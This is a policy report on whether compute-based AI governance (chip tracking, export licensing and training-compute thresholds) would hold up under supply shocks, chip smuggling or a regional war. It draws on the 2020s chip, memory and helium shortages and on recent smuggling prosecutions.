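# Would Compute-Based AI Governance Survive a Major Supply Shock or Regional Conflict?

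## What is compute-based AI governance, and what does it depend on?

Compute-based AI governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence through the computing power it runs on, known as compute. Compute comes from specialised chips, and people measure it in chips or in the arithmetic operations the chips carry out (FLOP, short for floating-point operations). Governments have three main instruments, some in force and some only proposed: tracking chips after their sale, licensing their export, and setting compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a model or its developer has legal duties. All three depend on a working chip industry and on officials who can do their jobs. A pandemic, a surge in smuggling or a war over Taiwan could disrupt either.

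### From design to data centre

An AI chip is a data-centre processor built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100 or H200. Each one is a package of several pieces of silicon. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to them supply data fast enough to keep the logic busy.

Chip production starts with design, which Nvidia, an American company, leads. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip. AMD competes with it, and Broadcom designs chips for Google. These firms send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which builds up the circuits on silicon wafers, each yielding many dies. TSMC fabricates roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to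 *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make the memory, called HBM, by stacking ordinary memory dies on top of one another. The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, but repeated cycles of boom and overbuilding bankrupted most of the others. A step called advanced packaging then fixes the logic and memory onto a single base. TSMC dominates this step too, and nearly every major AI chip goes through its packaging process, CoWoS.

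Server makers mount the packaged chips in machines with networking and power supplies. Nvidia's DGX server holds eight AI chips and draws about 10 kilowatts. Finally, a data centre operator wires thousands of these servers into one cluster. Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which Sastry and colleagues estimate would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Most AI developers rent such machines, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental market outside China.

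This supply chain can't expand quickly, because a new fabrication plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. In May 2026 TSMC had one plant producing in Arizona and five more planned, so a customer who lost access to TSMC's plants in Taiwan would have little choice but to wait.

### The three instruments

Tracking applies to individual chips after they leave the seller. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) counts a global registry of compute, a chain of custody for chips and checks on a chip's location after sale as forms of tracking. In the United States the main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which is still a bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that exported AI chips have a mechanism for detecting diversion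 to a user or country that their export terms forbid (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism could be inspections, attestations by companies or location signals from the chip itself (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*). By July there was a move to put three export-control measures into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a slate of chip bills for that package in early December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

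Licensing applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands. The seller needs an export licence, which is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given country and user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the system. American controls on AI chips bound for China have applied since October 2022, and the latest revision took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for more destinations and extends control to data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS runs the revised rule but did not write it, and its announcement credits the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026).

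Compute thresholds apply to developers and their models, regardless of where the chips came from. The European Union has one in force. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The European Commission can revise the figure. The United States had a federal reporting threshold under Executive Order 14110 from October 2023 until a new administration revoked the order in January 2025.

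California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws for the developers of the most capable models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, compares the three laws. California's, which defines the models it covers by their training compute, took effect in January 2026. New York requires developers to register by 1 January 2027, and the Illinois law takes effect that year, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). According to Ansari, compute thresholds shared a weakness as of April 2026, because regulators depended on developers' own figures for how much compute they used, and neither the EU nor the United States had built an independent way to check them.

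### Why govern chips at all?

The standard argument comes from Sastry and colleagues, a group of 19 researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. AI developers need data, algorithms and compute, and using more compute has reliably produced more capable models. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, which anyone who gets hold of it can copy for almost nothing. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips, however, are physical objects with finite capacity, so computing power that one user occupies is unavailable to others. The group therefore argues that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that a highly concentrated industry produces it.

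Large computing clusters are detectable because of their size. A cluster can fill a building as big as several football fields and draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes, and its owner needs permits to build it. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Tracking relies on this detectability, but it is poorly suited to catching smugglers, who move hardware in crates that are much harder for satellites to find than a data centre. The authors concede that an operator could also hide a whole data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building does not reveal what its computers are doing.

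Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep everyone else from using it, most simply by disconnecting it from the network. Governments use this property when they license chip sales, because the seller keeps the chip until the government approves the sale. After delivery, the buyer decides who can use the chip, and the licensing office has only the buyer's promises and whatever it can check for itself.

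Compute thresholds depend on being able to measure compute. Officials can count chips, and each chip model has a rated speed, memory and bandwidth, which export rules also use to define the chips they restrict. Measuring the compute used in a particular training run is harder, and Sastry and colleagues note that the methods are not fully standardised. They also treat training compute as a rough guide to what a model can do, one that regulators would have to update as algorithms improve.

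Concentration helps licensing most, because a government with the cooperation of a few firms can reach nearly all new chips. It would also help a registry, which could start recording chips as they leave the factory. But the same concentration that lets officials count chips as they leave TSMC also means that one outbreak or blockade could cut output for everybody, including the governments that control the supply. Concentration is also less permanent than excludability and quantifiability, which are close to facts of physics. It depends on the state of the industry in a given decade, and the authors say it could change.

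The four properties are not enough by themselves to govern AI. Ansari points out that export controls depend on officials being able to verify how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and keep restricted customers from renting equivalent machines. The controls themselves do not provide these abilities. Sastry and colleagues add that some dangerous specialised models need little compute, and that careless controls could threaten privacy or concentrate power.

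### New chips and installed chips

Licensing mainly governs new production, while tracking governs the installed base, which is every AI chip already delivered and working. Thresholds apply to training runs on any chip, though in practice developers train on installed chips.

The difference is hard to see during a boom. CNAS estimates that production of AI compute is growing more than threefold a year. At exactly threefold, and ignoring chips that wear out, each year's output is about two-thirds of all the compute produced to date (1 divided by 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + ...). A government that had lost track of every older chip could therefore still reach most of the world's AI compute through one year of careful licensing. If production stopped, it would lose that advantage. The licensing office would have few applications to decide, the installed base would be all the compute there is, and gaps in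 officials' earlier records of it would start to matter a great deal.

In a smuggling surge, by contrast, factories keep running and BIS keeps issuing licences, but each diverted shipment makes the record of where chips are less accurate.

The November 2026 rule partly extends licensing to chips that have already been sold. It covers later transfers within a country and changes of use, so a data centre that bought chips for permitted customers may need a licence before it provides large amounts of compute to Chinese ones. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. But the duty to get a licence depends on what the parties know about how a chip is used, and without tracking, BIS would have to rely on paperwork, informants and luck to detect breaches.

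Better hardware would not close the gap soon. Engineers have proposed chips with a built-in guarantee processor that could prove to outsiders how the chip's owner was using it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on such designs, accept that someone would still have to register and manage older chips without the feature, because an owner could otherwise stockpile them and train prohibited models on them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, followed by another 4 years for it to spread widely enough. Because new features spread only as new chips replace old ones, a shock that stopped production would also stop the spread and leave governments with the chips least suited to remote checking.

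### What it would mean to survive

A law can stay in force through a crisis and still have no effect, so a compute-based policy survives only if it meets four conditions: its rules stay in force, officials can still administer them, they still cover the chips that matter, and they still change what actors can do. A policy can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Recent American policy has failed or nearly failed each one, even without a pandemic or a war.

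Executive Order 14110 did not stay in force. It lasted less than 15 months, and its reporting threshold went with it.

The AI Diffusion Rule shows that a rule can remain in law without being enforced. BIS issued it in January 2025 to create a tiered, worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May 2025, under the next administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally remove most of the provisions until November 2026. For those 18 months, exporters were unsure which parts still applied. The decision not to enforce the rule was political, but closed borders or an overwhelmed licensing office could have much the same effect.

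Coverage is harder to judge because the chips that matter change. BIS justified its November rule by citing the risk that customers would evade shipment limits by renting chips in third countries. A chip can be in its licensed location and still serve a customer the controls are meant to exclude. Old chips also continue to matter when new ones are scarce, because developers keep using them. CNAS reports that the H100, which dates from 2023, cost more to rent in 2026 than it had several years before.

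The last test compares the outcome under a control with what would have happened without it. In March 2026, regulatory uncertainty stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and Nvidia moved manufacturing capacity at TSMC to newer chips that American companies had already ordered. Policy clearly changed who got chips in that case, even though the rules were unsettled. If a war stopped TSMC's production, Chinese buyers would also go without chips, but the war would be the cause. A control would pass the test only if it had an effect beyond that of the shortage.

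Three kinds of shock could make these tests harder to meet. A pandemic-scale disruption shuts factories and ports, makes demand swing sharply, and keeps officials at home, so it first affects whether anyone can administer the rules. A surge in smuggling can leave the law and the licensing office intact while more and more chips escape their control. A regional war, especially one over Taiwan, could cause all of these problems at once. It could stop most production of advanced chips, push governments to rewrite or suspend their rules within days, and end any access inspectors had on the other side.

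## What have recent shocks done to the supply of AI chips?

A supply shock is a sudden fall in available chips or their inputs, or a jump in demand that supply cannot meet. The chip industry has had three since 2020. Carmakers and other buyers ran out of chips during the pandemic, AI companies' demand has exceeded what factories can make since 2025, and the Iran war of 2026 cut off about 30 per cent of the world's helium, which chip plants need for cooling. Production of the most advanced chips continued through all three, so they are poor evidence about the effects of a war that stopped it, but better evidence about how long new supply takes to arrive and which buyers go without until then.

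| | Pandemic shortage | AI-driven shortage | Helium cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Buyers cancelled orders, then needed the chips after all | AI companies' demand outgrew logic and memory plants | War cut off Qatar's exports |
| Size | Forecast loss of $210 billion in carmakers' revenue in 2021 | Demand about three times TSMC's advanced capacity in late 2025; a standard memory chip at more than five times its price a year earlier | About 30 per cent of world helium supply |
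| Duration | 2020 to 2023, then a glut | From 2025; forecasts of its end run from 2027 to 2030 | From March 2026, unresolved in November |
| Who went short | Carmakers and electronics firms | Phone and PC makers, smaller buyers, and AI companies that wanted still more | At least one American chipmaker, in part |

### Cancelled orders and false demand

Early in the pandemic, carmakers and makers of consumer electronics expected a slump and cancelled their chip orders. Chipmakers gave the capacity to other customers, so none was available when the economy rebounded and carmakers tried to order again. According to CNAS, carmakers had to park expensive, unfinished vehicles at their plants because they lacked parts that cost a few dollars each. The usual figure for the damage, $210 billion, is a September 2021 forecast by the consultancy AlixPartners of the revenue carmakers would lose that year.

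*The Iran War's Helium disconnect* (Hutcheson, 2026), a note for the chip analysts TechInsights, attributes the carmakers' trouble more to their own ordering than to closed chip factories. It harshly criticizes their supply chain managers, who had also run out of capacitors about five years earlier. A buyer that cancels a chip order loses its place in the queue, and a manufacturer whose factories are full has no reason to give it back.

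Many buyers then overcorrected by booking the same chips twice to be sure of getting enough, and manufacturers expanded to meet the inflated orders. When the shortage eased, manufacturers had excess capacity and large losses. Memory makers were losing money in 2023 and 2024 and cut their investment in new plants. TSMC also spent less on capital equipment and construction in those two years than in 2022. The industry was therefore investing less just as AI companies began to want far more chips, following OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. CNAS considers this caution a direct cause of the next shortage.

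The carmakers lacked cheap chips, so their experience applies only loosely to AI chips. The double ordering is more relevant because it inflates order books. Anyone who judges demand from those books during a shortage, whether a factory planner or a licensing official, will overestimate it.

### Full factories and growing output

The AI-driven shortage came from rising demand rather than an accident. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure, and the supply chain could not keep up. The main bottleneck was advanced packaging in 2023, mostly electricity for data centres in 2024 and 2025, and the chips themselves by 2026.

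TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which make Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and Google's latest AI chips, ran at about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025. Since late that year TSMC has run them at close to 100 per cent, and sometimes above it, partly by putting off maintenance. In November 2025 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said demand was about three times what the company could produce on its advanced lines. By the spring of 2026 customers had booked all the capacity of its newer 2-nanometre process through 2028, and all the output of a fourth Arizona plant that was not yet under construction.

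Even the largest customers could not get all the capacity they wanted. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more from Nvidia and Broadcom. Google did not secure enough to meet its 2026 targets, and analysts cut their forecast of its AI chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because packaging capacity was short. In October, Wei said that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

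Yet output of AI compute was growing more than threefold a year throughout. Buyers received more than ever before, but less than they wanted. CNAS argues that scarcity gives the United States more leverage, since every chip has several willing buyers and the government can influence which of them gets it. This is plausible while factories keep producing new chips to allocate, but the leverage might not last through a year in which production fell.

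### Why memory ran short too

Phones and PCs use a standard working memory called DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). HBM is made by stacking DRAM dies and connecting them vertically. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, because the connections take up space on every die and one faulty die can spoil a whole stack. Each generation of AI chip also carries more HBM than the one before.

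For some years AI chipmakers got the memory they needed by buying a larger share of existing production. By 2026 AI accounted for most DRAM demand, which left much less production to take from other buyers.

Memory prices then rose very fast. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that buyers on contract paid $48 for a standard 16-gigabit DDR5 chip in September 2026, compared with $8.70 eleven months earlier. According to the research firm TrendForce, the industry's DRAM revenue reached almost $155 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when suppliers' inventories were at historic lows (Evertiq, *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand*, 2026). Revenue reached $192.6 billion in the third quarter (Evertiq, *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*, 2026). Another research firm, Counterpoint, put third-quarter revenue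 369 per cent above a year earlier, while the quantity of memory shipped rose only about 4 per cent, so nearly all of the increase came from higher prices (TechRadar, *Memory price skyrockets*).

Demand for ordinary memory was also a cause. HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter, even though HBM revenue nearly doubled, because revenue from ordinary memory grew faster. Counterpoint attributes this to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and rely heavily on general-purpose servers with ordinary memory. AI companies therefore compete with phone and PC makers both for the wafers that could become HBM and for ordinary memory.

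TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that memory and flash storage would take 47 per cent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, while their total spending rose by half. If these forecasts held, spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power, would fall by about 9 per cent in 2027 (1.5 × 0.32 ÷ 0.53 ≈ 0.91). That is hard to reconcile with the companies' plans for many more AI chips, so one of the forecasts may well be too high.

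Forecasters also disagree about quantities. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported in October that industry sources expected supply from the leading DRAM makers to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two to three quarters. But TrendForce expected shipments to grow in the fourth quarter as suppliers added capacity. A market-wide fall of 30 per cent or more would be extraordinary with every plant running. Han's sources may have been referring to the supply left for buyers without priority, which could shrink a great deal even as total supply grew.

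### Why more money does not bring more chips

Higher prices give manufacturers a strong reason to expand, but a new plant still takes two to four years or more. Much of that time is spent building the clean room, which must be nearly free of dust because a single speck can ruin a chip. The plant then needs lithography machines and other equipment, which were also in short supply in 2026. Memory makers used to increase output greatly by packing more bits onto each wafer, but progress in density has stalled over the past decade, so they now depend more on new buildings.

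Manufacturers also hesitate to expand because they must commit money years before they know whether demand will last. Wei told investors in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless expansion would be a disaster for TSMC. The three big memory companies, which survived earlier gluts, were wary too.

By October TSMC had overcome much of that reluctance. Wei said it had nearly 20 plants under construction and planned 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years, according to the transcript in 张's *台积电法说会* (2026). He also announced another 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, a break from TSMC's practice of not adding capacity to a process once it had reached its target. The new plant should begin volume production in the first half of 2028, which is quick for the industry but still more than a year after the announcement. Until then TSMC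 can add a little capacity by converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work, shifting production between older lines and getting more wafers out of each plant.

Estimates of when the shortage will end differ by several years:

- In April 2026 Wei expected that supply would not meet demand until 2027.
- Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, expects the worst stretch to last until the middle of 2027 and no balance before the second half of 2028.
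- SK Hynix said in October that the memory shortage would last until 2030.
- Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new plants to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, and points out that memory booms have always ended when the new supply arrived.

Sellers of memory have an interest in predicting a long shortage, since it encourages customers to sign contracts early. TrendForce, which does not sell memory, forecast in November that DRAM prices would keep rising through 2027 but at a slowing rate, by 5 to 10 per cent in the first quarter and by 0 to 5 per cent in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, it had said that price increases should accelerate in the first quarter. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International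 Studies, raises the opposite risk, overcapacity. If the pandemic pattern repeats, the plants that companies are now starting will open during a glut, and investment will fall again.

### Who gets the chips

Part of the memory market goes to the highest bidders, usually AI companies, but much of the supply never reaches open bidding. SK Hynix has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term agreements. Evertiq reports that such agreements set price ceilings on nearly half of the volume that customers buy across the DRAM market. Where a ceiling applies, the seller cannot raise the price enough to match demand to supply, so it has to decide how much each customer receives.

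Memory makers kept moving production towards server memory in the fourth quarter of 2026 and left phone makers on tight quotas, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026). PC makers received their agreed 2026 volumes quarter by quarter, but were buying heavily because they may get less in 2027. Manufacturers made more of the smaller modules that cloud companies wanted, but even these deliveries did not match orders because components and packaging and testing capacity were short.

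A contract may not guarantee delivery. Team Group's Chen said in November that his company could not get the full volume it had contracted for and had to buy the rest on the spot market at 30 to 50 per cent above contract prices. He expected a time when "even money can't buy goods".

TSMC allocates capacity partly by how much it trusts a customer's demand to last. It has kept capacity for customers with a long record of steady demand, such as Apple, even though AI companies would pay more, as a hedge against a collapse in AI spending. It has also started checking on its customers' customers, and Wei said in October that it had sent teams to American data centre sites to see how construction was going and whether power would be ready. TSMC wanted to avoid building plants for demand that might not materialise, which is the mistake the industry made after the pandemic. The visits also set a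 small precedent for compute governance, since they suggest that data centre companies will allow a supplier on site when their chip supply depends on it.

People who were not buying AI chips lost the most. In May CNAS cited forecasts that the PC market would shrink by 11 per cent in 2026 and the smartphone market by 13 per cent. By November the research firm IDC expected phone shipments to fall by 16.7 per cent. Samsung made a record operating profit of roughly $80 billion in the third quarter, but its mobile and network division made an operating loss. Smaller memory companies such as Nanya and Winbond did well by making the older types of DRAM that the three big producers were moving away from.

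Academic researchers also risk being priced out. Congress approved $30 million in fiscal 2026 for the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to computing power. CNAS calculates that private companies were investing about $23,000 in AI for every dollar of that funding.

Export controls limited which countries could buy chips. Within those limits, a few manufacturers decided how to divide the scarce supply, based on contracts, profit and past dealings. A government that wanted to redirect chips to hospitals, safety researchers or its own agencies would have to interfere with agreements that already run to 2028.

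### The helium cut-off

The Iran war cut off supplies of helium, which chip plants cannot do without. Plants blow helium across the back of a wafer to cool it evenly while they etch it to form transistors. Neon could in principle do a similar job, but one physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) said it might cost 10,000 times as much.

Helium is a by-product of natural gas, and Qatar made about 30 per cent of the world's supply at a single site, Ras Laffan. Its state gas company halted production there on 2 March 2026 after Iranian drone attacks. Later that month, further strikes caused damage that the company said would take years to repair and would cut its annual helium exports by 14 per cent. Iran had also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the export route for any helium Qatar could still produce.

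Chipmakers in East Asia were badly exposed to disruption of Qatar's helium supply. Taiwan bought nearly 88 per cent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's memory, got about 65 per cent of its helium from Qatar.

*Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026) reported on 21 March that helium spot prices had doubled and that shortages would begin within weeks, once the last prewar shipments had arrived. About 200 of the special containers that carry liquid helium, which cost about $1 million each, were stuck in the Middle East. They can hold helium for only 35 to 48 days before it begins to escape. But experts in the report thought a full-blown crisis unlikely. Suppliers ration helium by importance, with chipmaking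 and medicine near the top, and helium is such a small part of a chip's cost that manufacturers can outbid almost anyone. The Korean memory makers probably had several months' stock, and TSMC said it expected no significant impact.

Ten days later Hutcheson went further and called the cut-off "most likely a nothing burger" for chip sales. He had looked at nine earlier disasters, one of which destroyed half the world's capacity to make a packaging material. In the year after each disaster, average sales and the number of chips sold were both slightly above their five-year moving averages. He concluded that chip companies' supply managers had worked around the problem every time.

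Hutcheson's conclusion is stronger than his statistics support. He concedes that the monthly variations could be noise. An average over nine disasters can also hide a severe one, and a moving average centred on the disaster includes the months after it, so a long slump would lower the baseline and look smaller than it was. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, did not share Hutcheson's confidence and was still warning in June that helium was an overlooked bottleneck for AI chips (Zafar, 2026, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*).

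Events have so far favoured Hutcheson. Physical quantities are better evidence of this than chip sales, because rising memory prices alone would have sharply increased sales in 2026, even if some plants had stood idle. For the same reason, the record profit reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) proves little about helium. In the third quarter, about half a year into the cut-off, TSMC shipped more wafers than in the quarter before. Its finance chief gave this as the main reason why inventory had fallen from 87 days' worth to 82. Some of the increase may have come out of stock, and growth on the new 2-nanometre lines could mask a small loss elsewhere. A large loss would be hard to mask, because TSMC was already running its 3-nanometre plants at full capacity. Memory shipments also rose slightly.

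By November the same 30 per cent of world helium supply was still missing, but a chemistry professor interviewed by Marketplace had not heard of any company shutting a plant. The clearest sign of strain came from Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota, which said one of its three helium suppliers had restricted the company's allocation but did not report lost output. The public evidence therefore suggests no significant loss of leading-edge chips, though it does not rule out minor losses at smaller plants with less bargaining power.

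Chipmakers got through the helium disruption mainly by switching suppliers. By July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were buying more of their helium and other noble gases from the United States than from any other country, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). The switch took about four months. Russia imposed temporary export controls in April to protect its domestic supply, and China followed with a temporary export ban on 10 July. *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026) interprets the ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect a quick end to the trouble in the Middle East. If AI chips ran short, governments might well restrict their export too.

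By switching to US helium, Asian chipmakers have replaced one dependence with another, as Wang (2026) pointed out at the end of July in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*. The United States has less protection against a shortage than it used to, because it completed the sale of its federal helium reserve to the gas company Messer in 2024. In October the Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials, which gives producers access to more federal finance. An official there warned that helium "could be a single point of failure", as St. John (2026) reported in *U.S. says helium is now a critical material*.

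The loss of nearly a third of the world's helium supply did little visible damage to chip production because several countries produce helium, and helium from Texas cools a wafer as well as helium from Qatar. Customers who lost TSMC's advanced wafers could not switch suppliers in the same way, because no other company had comparable capacity to sell.

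## Does a shortage make chip smuggling worse?

Export controls bar many Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips, and some of them turn to smugglers. A worldwide shortage raises the price smugglers pay for chips as well as the price they can charge, so it makes smuggling more profitable only if it widens the gap between the legal price and the black-market price in China. That gap has grown enormously since late 2025, mainly, it seems, because of export controls and a crackdown on smugglers. The worldwide shortage probably played a smaller part.

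### How many chips have reached China?

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, describes diversion to China as indisputable but its exact volume as unknown. The published estimates extrapolate from cases that became public, and their ranges are very wide.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It uses a Monte Carlo model, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and records the spread of the totals. The model covers shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and front cloud companies that buy much larger lots and send part of them on. CNAS separately searched three Chinese online marketplaces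 and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable.

A later estimate covers the whole period to the end of 2025. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The researchers estimated the flow at two points, where chips leave the legal supply chain and where they are sold in China. To estimate how many chips left the supply chain, they listed public allegations of diversion, discounted them for errors and for chips that never arrived, and scaled the result up for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. To estimate sales,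 they multiplied the number of Chinese vendors that journalists had found by the volume each might sell, added an allowance for chips that bypass such vendors, and got 700,000.

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they share sources. Epoch AI took much of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS, and a lower estimate by ChinaTalk, 452,000 H100-equivalents, also started from the CNAS figure for 2024. Two cases, the Super Micro servers and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list of allegations. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that no Megaspeed chips reached China. It also depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling is discovered. The median guess is 25 per cent, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The range is 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60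 per cent in a footnote.

Only a tiny part of these totals is documented. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit, used trade and procurement records to identify 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, and 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes. Customs statistics suggest a much larger trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it does not prove smuggling, because two customs services can classify the same goods differently.

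If the figure of 660,000 is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including machines that Chinese companies rent abroad, which would lower the smuggled share to about a quarter. Even the low end of the range would be a serious leak in the licensing system.

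### What have prosecutors proved?

The largest prosecution concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer. Prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang of its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The indictment was filed under seal on 17 March 2026 and made public two days later. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the three directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, many of which went secretly to China.

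The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought. The announcement gives a value for diverted goods only from late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China. Prosecutors also allege that most of the servers the company ordered for the defendants ended up there.

Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, dates the start of the scheme to around 2024, while China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates it to around October 2023. The scheme had therefore probably run for more than a year before the large shipments of spring 2025. The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement what first aroused suspicion, but it described decoy servers that the group allegedly staged for the manufacturer's own audit in August 2025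 and for a later Commerce Department inspection. Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before the indictment became public.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Prosecutors still have to prove their case against Liaw, and nobody has yet established in court how much of the $2.5 billion reached China.

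A smaller case followed on 1 October 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) covers the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, on a three-count indictment. Prosecutors allege that Lui used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send more than $300 million in servers to China. An FBI official said the buyer was allegedly the Chinese government.

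Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is under criminal investigation. The Commerce and Justice Departments described how the case developed in a joint statement, which appears in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Commerce officials noticed suspicious activity through their own monitoring and opened an inquiry in 2024. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then took the lead.

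The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, only on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the inspection. It cited a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule contains no finding that diversion occurred. Singapore's police found too little evidence to charge Huang over suspected false declarations, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information. They were still investigating the company in late November, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

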